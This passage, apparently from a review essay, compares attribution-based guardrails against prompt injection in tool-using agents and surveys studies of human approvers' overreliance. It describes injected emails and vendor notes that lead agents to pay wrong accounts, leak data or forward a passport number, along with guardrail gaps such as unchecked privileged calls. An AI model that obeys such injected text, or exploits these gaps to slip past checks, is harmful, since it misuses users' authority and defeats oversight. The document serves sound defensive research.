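Other rewards check support directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), for example, rewards a search agent when its cited pages support the facts that lead to the answer. This can be useful, but an agent could earn the reward by settling on an answer first and then finding pages that support it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, which targets post-rationalization more directly. But their test always plants the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray words there.

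### When a correct but unfaithful citation is enough

A reviewer who only needs to know whether a fact is true doesn't need to know how the model found it. If the cited page is reliable and states the fact, that confirms it, even if the model answered from memory and found the page afterwards. In the invoice case, the approver can compare the account number in the payment with the invoice record. If the numbers match and the record is genuine, it doesn't matter whether the agent copied the number from the record or from the ledger.

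Checking a citation works only if the reviewer opens the source and can judge it. Wallat and colleagues note that in law and medicine the documents may be too complex for a simple check. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns against treating model-written legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning. Even an easy check covers only the cited source, which another document in the context may contradict.

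Finding out why an agent acted requires a faithful citation. Suppose an agent pays a supplier before the goods arrive and cites the user's request as its reason. The user did ask for the payment, so the citation is correct. But if the agent paid early because the supplier pressed for immediate payment in an email, the citation is unfaithful and directs the investigator to the wrong text. The investigator might then rewrite the user's instructions and leave the agent just as vulnerable to the next such email.

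Rerunning the agent without the email could reveal the mistake. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses separate measures for whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

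## Letting attribution scores allow or block an agent's action

After a payment goes wrong, an investigator can rerun the agent without the supplier's email. A guardrail, software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, can run a similar test on a proposed payment. Since no person reads the result, someone has to decide in advance which scores let the payment through.

### Why attribution seems suited to catching prompt injection

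Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize the day's unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The assistant has to read that email to summarize it, and it may follow the instruction.

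Many defenses look for text that resembles an attack. In tests by He and colleagues, several of them stopped attacks with familiar wording but let through many with less familiar wording. Attribution depends less on wording, because an injection succeeds only if it changes what the agent does, and a leave-one-out score measures that change. *CausalArmor* reports that in ordinary runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, the user's request had the most influence on privileged actions. When an injection succeeded, the request lost most of its influence, and one piece of outside text became dominant.

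### CausalArmor's margin

When the agent proposes a privileged action Y, CausalArmor uses a smaller stand-in model to compute leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result. It divides every score by |Y|, the number of tokens in the agent's output, and flags a tool result S if

score(S) / |Y| > score(request) / |Y| − τ

With the margin τ at zero, the rule flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the request did. Dividing by the action's length makes no difference at zero, because both scores are divided by the same number. At a positive margin, this division stops the rule from being stricter for short actions than for long ones.

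In the invoice case, the request scores 3.69 and no other source scores more than 0.05, so CausalArmor would flag nothing. Without the ledger copy, the invoice record would be the only source of the bank details, and its score would rise to about 3.0. If the payment call has 20 tokens, the normalized scores are about 0.185 for the request and 0.15 for the record. The payment still passes at a margin of zero, but a margin of 0.04 flags the record because the agent needs the account number on it.

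When text is flagged, a second language model rewrites it, removing instructions and keeping facts. CausalArmor then blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged text, to remove the influence that text has already had on it. The agent then chooses its action again, so the flag itself does not block the payment. When the reasoning was not blanked out, the average share of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

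The table shows results for three agents under AgentDojo's standard attack. All three are built on models from 2025. PromptArmor is a defense that cleans every tool result. Times are relative to an agent with no defense.

| Agent's model | Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Time per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.44 |
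| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0.0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0.0% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

CausalArmor was about as secure as cleaning everything, but it took less time and caused fewer tasks to fail. The two stronger models' completion rates on ordinary tasks still fell by six or seven points. On DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and tailors its injections, CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

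It is less clear how selective the rule is in practice. Ahad and colleagues could not find released code for this part of CausalArmor, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Attacks succeeded against their version 3.4% of the time, but it flagged something in 18 of 26 ordinary privileged decisions, and cleaning took about 2.4 seconds each time. If the original behaves similarly, some of its security may come from cleaning often rather than from recognizing attacks.

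### What the bound on attacks assumes

*CausalArmor* also proves an upper bound on the chance of a successful attack. For a task with T steps and M malicious actions available at each step,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

The first assumption is that, with the outside text removed, the agent gives the authorized action a log-probability at least β higher than that of any malicious action. The second is that whatever outside text remains after cleaning widens this gap by at least γ for every malicious action. Each malicious action then has a probability of at most e^−(β + γ), and summing over actions and steps gives the bound. With ten steps and five malicious actions, β + γ = 10 limits the risk to about 0.2%, while β + γ = 5 limits it only to 34%.

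The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured β and γ for all the actions they have to cover. The evidence for them is that agents usually complete ordinary tasks and that the user's request regained its lead in the scores after cleaning. But β has to hold at the worst step of a task, which a high average success rate doesn't guarantee. The assumption about γ also requires that CausalArmor flagged the malicious text from the scores, since it cleans only what it flags. The margin τ does not appear in the bound, and the developers argue, but do not prove, that a larger margin should increase γ.

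*CausalArmor* describes M as a number of tools, which is also a problem because a payment to the wrong account uses the same tool as a payment to the right one. If every possible wrong account counted as a separate action, M would be enormous, and the bound would be uninformative unless β + γ were much larger.

### AttriGuard's survival test

Deleting outside text can't distinguish a tool result that tells the agent to pay someone from one that supplies the account number for a payment the user wants. Either deletion may make the payment disappear. He and colleagues therefore weaken the text instead of deleting it. AttriGuard, their guardrail, works in three steps:

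1. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts but lose some of their power to direct the agent. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and commands become reports of commands. An order to send a report, for example, turns into a remark that the text calls for sending one.
2. The same agent chooses its next action again, using the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay exactly as they were, so that a different choice now is more likely to come from the rewriting than from an earlier difference in planning.
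3. AttriGuard looks for the proposed call among the calls from the second run. If the tool and the arguments match, the call goes ahead. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and continues the task. The original run keeps the unaltered tool results, so the rewriting can't corrupt an account number in a call that goes ahead.

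In principle, this measures the same kind of quantity as leave-one-out, namely how much the log-probability of the call drops when the outside text is weakened. In practice, AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears, so it works with closed models that return no probabilities, but the result is much coarser.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero or nearly zero for four models and four kinds of attack wording. With GPT-4.1-mini, more weakening stopped more attacks but preserved fewer ordinary tasks. Rewriting only the structured data let 12.2% of attacks succeed and preserved 76.5% of tasks, while the standard setting stopped all the attacks and preserved 70.6%. He and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that knew how the defense worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases, compared with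 30% to 82% against three other defenses.

These figures leave out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, which the researchers placed outside the defense's scope. In some of these cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in outside text. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, for example, the file legitimately determines what the agent does, and the security question is who may edit it.

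AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, and it can block legitimate calls. Task completion fell most, by about 20 points, for a Llama model on travel tasks with up to 18 tool calls. Each call must pass its own test, so small error rates add up. If each legitimate call had a 98% chance of passing, all 18 would pass only 70% of the time. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a competing defense, tested AttriGuard with two other models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks. At most 1.2% of attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7 to 18 points, compared with the typical loss of about 3% reported by He and colleagues.

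### The same payment with the account number from elsewhere

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a guardrail responds to missing authorization or merely to outside influence. When an attack succeeds, the outside text, the agent's action and the user's authorization have usually all changed together. In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues published an experiment that separates them. They constructed 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding a calendar participant and adding a Slack user. For a payment, the three versions to compare would be:

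| Recipient | Source of the account number | Did the user authorize the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | User's request | Yes |
| Alice | Legitimate tool result | Yes |
| Mallory | Outside text | No |

The first two rows describe the same payment to the same account and differ only in where the account number came from. The researchers scored each version as CausalArmor's rule does, by subtracting the influence of outside text from the influence of the user's request, so a lower score looks more like an attack. They used two scoring models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

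| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that shifted toward the attack side when the value came from the tool | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average size of that shift | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between the unauthorized action and the authorized one using the tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless change moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The unauthorized actions scored worse on average, so the signal contains information about attacks. But the harmless change had about twice the average effect. With the margin at zero, it switched the verdict from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases under Llama and 18 under Gemma, and never in the other direction.

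The scorers behaved as a faithful measure of influence should. In every case, the request lost influence and the tool result gained it. The value that had moved accounted for 99.7% of the shift under Llama and 96.4% under Gemma. The error comes from treating a change in influence as a change in authorization.

The harmless situation also arises outside constructed cases. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks. The request had more influence than the tool results in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary value, compared with 16.7% where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points, but the direction is what one would expect, since people use these agents because they can look things up.

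### How much a flag is worth

A flag's likelihood ratio is the share of unauthorized actions that the guardrail flags divided by the share of authorized actions that it flags. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence that a flagged action is unauthorized. Multiplying the odds that an action is unauthorized before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it.

At a margin of zero, the Llama scorer flagged 36 of 48 unauthorized actions and 30 of 48 authorized ones, for a ratio of 36/30 = 1.2. Suppose that 1% of an agent's privileged actions are unauthorized. The odds before the flag are 1 to 99, and

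odds after the flag = (1/99) × 1.2 = 0.0121

which is a probability of about 1.2%. In a batch of 10,000 actions, the guardrail would flag 75 of the 100 unauthorized ones along with roughly 6,190 of the 9,900 that the user had authorized.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions flagged | 36 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Authorized actions flagged | 30 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.20 | 1.26 |
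| Chance that a flagged action is unauthorized | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Chance that an unflagged action is unauthorized | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Under Gemma, the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. It reduces the chance that an action is unauthorized from 1% to 0.3%, because the scorer missed only 4 of the 48 unauthorized actions. A guardrail could reasonably let unflagged actions through and send flagged ones to a better check. A flag alone would be a poor reason to block a payment, and a worse reason to accuse a supplier of an attack.

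A stricter threshold gives stronger evidence but misses more. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold and found that avoiding every false alarm meant missing 75.0% of unauthorized actions under Llama and 62.5% under Gemma. Seeing no false alarms in 48 authorized actions would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6%, even if the actions were independent. At that rate, and with Llama's 25% detection rate, a flag would raise the chance that an action is unauthorized from 1% to about 4%. The uncertainty is greater still because the 48 actions came from only 24 cases and the researchers chose the threshold using the same data.

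Constructed cases don't show how often the guardrail would flag actions in deployment, and the 1% is only an assumption. The researchers built closely matched pairs and supplied the unauthorized actions themselves rather than letting an agent choose them. A real attack may change more than the recipient, which could make it easier to detect. To get a usable ratio, an operator would have to measure how often the guardrail flags their own agent's authorized actions, including those that depend on lookups, and how often it flags realistic test attacks.

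The weak ratio is less damaging for CausalArmor than for a guardrail that blocks whatever it flags, because a false flag in CausalArmor mainly causes a delay of a few seconds and perhaps the loss of some useful detail in the rewritten text. A defense can therefore do well on a benchmark even if its flags are poor evidence of an attack.

### After the flag

A guardrail can use the scores just to select text for closer reading. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor in which a language model applies explicit rules to the selected text. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, when the outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.25. At that ratio, a flag raises a 1% chance that an action is unauthorized to about 5%. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the monitor detected the conflict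 but not whether the agent had resisted it, so it flagged all 48 actions and the ratio fell to 1.

In a separate test with 200 inputs, this monitor reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0% but also cut completed tasks from 60% to 28%. On AgentDyn, *AgentWatcher* reports no successful attacks and 48.3% of ordinary tasks completed. It attributes part of the loss in task completion to harmless instructions that are hard to tell from malicious ones.

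AttriGuard's results were harder to predict from its parts. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones:

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the second run matched exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 (66% of those reviewed) | 86 (85% of those reviewed) |
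| Blocked in total | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The judging model was stricter with unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked a larger share of authorized actions than of unauthorized ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing only the judging model would have made AttriGuard look better than it was.

AttriGuard's results in complete runs were more encouraging. Ahad and colleagues had the agent complete 14 ordinary tasks with and without the defense. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The 95% interval for the reduction is wide, at 4 to 43 percentage points, but excludes zero. The researchers had expected the defense to reduce authorized outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the user's request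 than when it agreed, but the difference was in the opposite direction.

In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. In all nine runs where it blocked an authorized action, the user's intended outcome never occurred. When there was no conflicting text, the authorized outcome occurred in 101 of 140 runs without the defense and 87 of 140 with it. An operator therefore has to weigh a large reduction in unauthorized outcomes under attack against some loss of authorized outcomes in ordinary use, which is usually far more common.

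The audit also found a flaw in the tested version, which the researchers have disclosed. After an intervention, some later actions ran without the usual check, including 18 of 168 privileged calls. Anyone evaluating such a guardrail should therefore count how many privileged actions it inspects, as well as how many it blocks.

Figures for "tasks completed" can hide errors too. In 13 of the 420 complete runs, the benchmark counted the task as successful even though the effect the user had authorized did not survive. In another experiment, Ahad and colleagues had three models regenerate single privileged decisions and then replayed the rest of each original run. The task still passed in 23 of 78 model-and-decision pairs in which the immediate action or its effect had changed. In 22 of these, the model had called the right tool, so checking the tool's name would not have revealed the change.

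### Checking authorization separately

An agent with access to a bank account resembles what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as a case of this problem. It argues that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority addresses only the symptom, and that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause if outside influence is ignored.

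Some unauthorized actions involve no attacker. *AgentDoG* (2026), which uses attribution to diagnose actions after the event, describes a user who asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list contains three people with that name, and the agent picks a coworker without asking. The list had to influence the payment, and there was no injection. The agent's mistake was to guess at something only the user could answer. One scoring model traced the action to the reasoning step that contained this guess. Another ranked the confirmation message highly, although it arrived after the payment and could not have caused it.

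Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, give attribution a narrower job. At each step, their agent also predicts which tools it may need next. If it then proposes an unexpected tool, ActGuard scores passages of outside text by how much they favor that tool over the most plausible expected one:

score = (fall in the proposed tool's log-probability) − (fall in the expected tool's log-probability)

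A passage's score is the fall for the proposed tool minus the fall for the expected one. Each fall is the effect of masking the passage, divided by the number of tokens in the tool's name. If masking a passage lowers both tools by 1.0, the passage scores zero. If it lowers the proposed tool by 2.0 and raises the expected one by 0.5, the passage scores 2.5. The effects of information that both tools need therefore largely cancel out. ActGuard also merges near-identical passages before scoring, because copies would hide one another's influence.

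This comparison can't detect a wrong payee if the agent calls the expected tool. For arguments such as addresses and account numbers, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for similar text. A verifying model then reads the matching passages, the user's request and the proposed action, and masks only the passages it judges malicious. The scores determine what the verifier examines, but not whether the action goes ahead.

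SARA, the defense in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, keeps separate records of what outside text proposed and what the user authorized. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations, targets and effects. A separate model reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal and records any action that the text urges. For example, it records a request to forward a report to an address, but not the same address listed as contact information. Once such a request has appeared, any action with outside effects must fit the user's goal, follow from earlier permitted steps and have a legitimate basis for every argument.

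A lookup can therefore supply an account number for a payment the user requested, but it can't add a new recipient. Across two models and two benchmarks, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 6 to 12 points. With AttriGuard, that rate fell by 7 to 18 points in the same tests, though SARA's developers ran the comparison. SARA also roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

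Tracking outside influence was still useful. When the developers removed the record of what outside text had proposed, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 3.37%, even though SARA kept checking actions against the user's request. When they instead removed the record of legitimate lookups, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 53% of the users' tasks under attack instead of 63%, because SARA could no longer tell where many necessary values had come from.

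In the invoice case, a check like this could establish that the user requested the payment and that the account number came from a permitted lookup, but not that the bank details are correct. SARA does not cover attacks that rely only on false data, so someone still has to compare the number with a record from outside the agent's context.

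## Showing attributions to a person who must approve

The last check on an answer or a payment is often a person who reads the screen and clicks "approve" or "refuse". That person can accept something wrong (overreliance) or refuse something right. A ranking of sources, a citation or a highlighted sentence can make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common, and an average over both hides this. Most of the relevant experiments tested links, highlights and written explanations rather than attribution scores, and most were about answers rather than actions, so they apply to approvers only by analogy.

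### Highlights that speed up checking

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and mark them again wherever they reappeared in the written reasoning. The colored marks let a reader see which part of the question each step refers to. They resemble citations more than attribution scores, because the model wrote them itself and nobody tested what it had relied on.

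The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, saw only highlighted answers, and the others saw only answers with the highlights removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
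| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with the highlights took a quarter less time but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. Results varied a lot from student to student. If the two groups were about the same size, the harm on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right answers, because the harm is roughly 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and the gain is smaller than its standard error.

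Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right much more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy on realistic data. With these figures, highlights improve accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and people check 1,000 of its answers. Highlights raise their accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%. People wrongly reject about 54 fewer right answers, but accept about 9 more wrong ones. Highlights are therefore worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for trivia questions, but a payment to the wrong account can easily do more harm than that.

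### Sources and explanations next to an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied what people saw next to an answer. In their main experiment, 308 people answered difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each person saw eight of Theta's answers, four of them wrong. An answer appeared alone, with a paragraph explaining it, with three sources, or with both the explanation and the sources. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

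| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but people who had them still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The figures are low partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, and the wrong answer often sounded likelier than the right one. So the differences between rows are more informative than the levels.

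Most of the benefit of sources disappeared when an explanation came with them. People may have felt less need to check, since they opened a source for 22% of the wrong answers that had an explanation and 28% of those that didn't, though that difference could be chance. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so opening them may help less than this gap suggests.

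The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which limits how far the result applies to other settings. Opening a page can correct an error only if the page has the correct information. The Reddit joke about glue, for example, would have confirmed the bad advice. ChatGPT wrote the answers and another system, Perplexity, found the sources, so the sources helped even though ChatGPT could not have used them.

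When the AI was wrong, people with sources also felt surer of themselves, with an average confidence of 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 for an answer alone.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. Each explanation was tied to a particular question, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an approver may gain more from seeing the text that conflicts with an output than the text that contributed most to it. In the invoice case, the conflicting text could be a sentence in the supplier's email asking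 to hold the payment.

### Retrieved passages and generated explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether entries in a table were correct. A model had filled in the table from science news articles, with entries such as a study's location and its main finding. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. As a baseline, one group had the complete article. The second group had the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-overlap scorer, ranked closest to the entry, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

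The published averages give overall accuracy and the share of entries people accepted, but accuracy on the wrong entries appears only in a chart. It can be worked out from the averages:

share of wrong entries accepted = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The last two columns of the table come from this kind of calculation and are approximate.

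| What people saw | Average time | Overall accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Generated explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People using the explanations missed most of the errors, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the explanations, because they were the fastest.

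The researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong entry anyway. The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument that participants took for a check, and an explanation that gave the case for and against might do better. Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups).

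BM25 is weak evidence of what caused an output, but it did well here because participants were judging whether the article supported each entry. When an entry was wrong, the software returned the paragraphs that shared the most words with it, and readers could see the mismatch. However, people using these passages also rejected more of the correct entries. For entries that listed or summarized several points, accuracy was highest with the full article, though its lead over the passages could have been due to chance. Three paragraphs may leave out something the reader needs.

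### Good and bad highlights in the context

In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) highlighted the sentences that supported an answer, so their method is corroborative despite the title. Twelve people judged answers with no highlights, with highlights from a small model not trained for the task, and with highlights from a model of the same size that the researchers had trained for it. On HotpotQA, the untrained model's F1 score for finding supporting sentences was 8.9, compared with 78.2 for the trained one.

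| Highlights | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| From the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Bad highlights made people slightly faster and less accurate than no highlights. With only 12 participants, the two-point gain from good highlights could easily be due to chance. The results also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the good highlights caused people to accept more errors, as the colored facts did in the *HoT* study.

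Showing attributions may raise people's trust in an AI even when much of its answer is wrong. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers had made about half of the answer wrong, and the correct source text was on the same screen. Participants gave the AI higher trust ratings for the same answer when the relevant parts of the source were highlighted, or when reference numbers linked the answer to the source, than when the screen had neither. Everyone rated the plain version first, so some of the increase may come from growing used to the task. Participants also only gave ratings and did not have to accept or reject anything.

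### Would faithful scores help?

A limited search found no trial that randomly assigned approvers to see faithful or unfaithful attribution scores for a language model. The claims below about such scores are therefore inferences from other systems.

The nearest experiment is an older one, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three classifiers and one of three displays: highlights on the four words that had most influenced the verdict, highlights on four random words, or no highlights. To check that the highlights of influential words were faithful, the researchers gave the most accurate classifier only those four words. It reached its original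 verdict 98% of the time, compared with 74% for random words.

They then measured how often participants who had labeled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong verdict, as a share of the opportunities to do so. The study had 286 participants after exclusions.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 36% | 17% | 6% |
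| 76% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 7% | 7% | 9% |

With the most accurate classifier, faithful highlights most often led people to follow its wrong predictions. People also took somewhat more of their chances to correct their own mistakes, 32% with faithful highlights and 26% with none. So faithful highlights made people follow the classifier more in general, and the increase was larger when it was wrong.

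These figures are rough. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in a set of 15 tweets, so each percentage in the top row is based on only 30 or so chances. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that a good classifier usually relies on sensible words, such as insults, and those words look like a good reason even when the verdict is wrong. The misread sales figure is a similar case.

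If this carries over to agents, replacing an unfaithful scorer with a faithful one would not by itself reduce overreliance, and could increase it. Faithful scores would still be better for an investigator, but they could distract an approver from checking whether the output is right.

With the most accurate classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust in it but followed its wrong predictions least often. Their reported trust would have been a poor guide to how often the classifier misled them, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on trust ratings like those that Do and colleagues collected.

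An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers randomly showed 41 domain experts either a model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw the model found it untrustworthy, but two of the three explanations led people to trust it. Their answers seemed to depend mostly on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw. An interface that shows only the top of a ranking could have a similar effect. In the invoice case, the top two sources under leave-one-out are the user's request and the email, so an approver who saw only those would not see either record of the bank details.

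A direct trial is not hard to design. Researchers would show approvers the same proposed actions with faithful scores, shuffled scores or no scores, and count unsafe approvals and needless refusals separately. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 30% to 20%, they would need about 290 decisions on unsafe proposals from each group. They would need more if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

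### Approving an agent's action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval prompts on actions that can look harmless one at a time. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

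Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but as a statement of consequences. In the example, the approver reads that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the user's restriction.

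| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with consequences stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step tests only how the information is arranged, and its effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. They had not registered their analysis in advance, and each interface had only 20 participants.

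Richer interfaces also made people refuse more legitimate requests. The extra information made approvals more reliable, but it did not make a refusal stronger evidence of a problem, because under all four interfaces people were about 5.5 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a legitimate one. Suppose that 1% of requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Out of 10,000 requests, they would approve 55 unsafe ones with the short description and 24 with the statement of consequences. Refusals of legitimate requests would rise from 825 to about 1,400, and someone would have to review each one again.

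The statements relied on recorded data lineage rather than attribution scores. For each new file the agent wrote, the software logged which files the agent had read beforehand and kept all of them as possible sources, whether or not their content was copied. This record shows where the data in a file could have come from, but not which text influenced the agent's decision to send it. The result therefore supports telling approvers what an action will do and where its contents came from, but provides little evidence about whether a ranking of influences would help.

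The statement did not improve on the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to describe such a chain. Every statement in the user study was correct, but in a separate test the monitoring software behind the statements detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately wrong statements. People might well believe such statements, judging by how they responded to the one-sided explanations that Irons and colleagues tested.

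### Finding errors faster and feeling surer

Better organized evidence can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in a log with screenshots. In an initial study, a participant ordering a pizza and side dishes believed the log's record that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two.

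The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements of a task and the agent's assumptions, with a check mark next to each requirement the agent had met and links to the relevant steps. Twelve people judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the standard log. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
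| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

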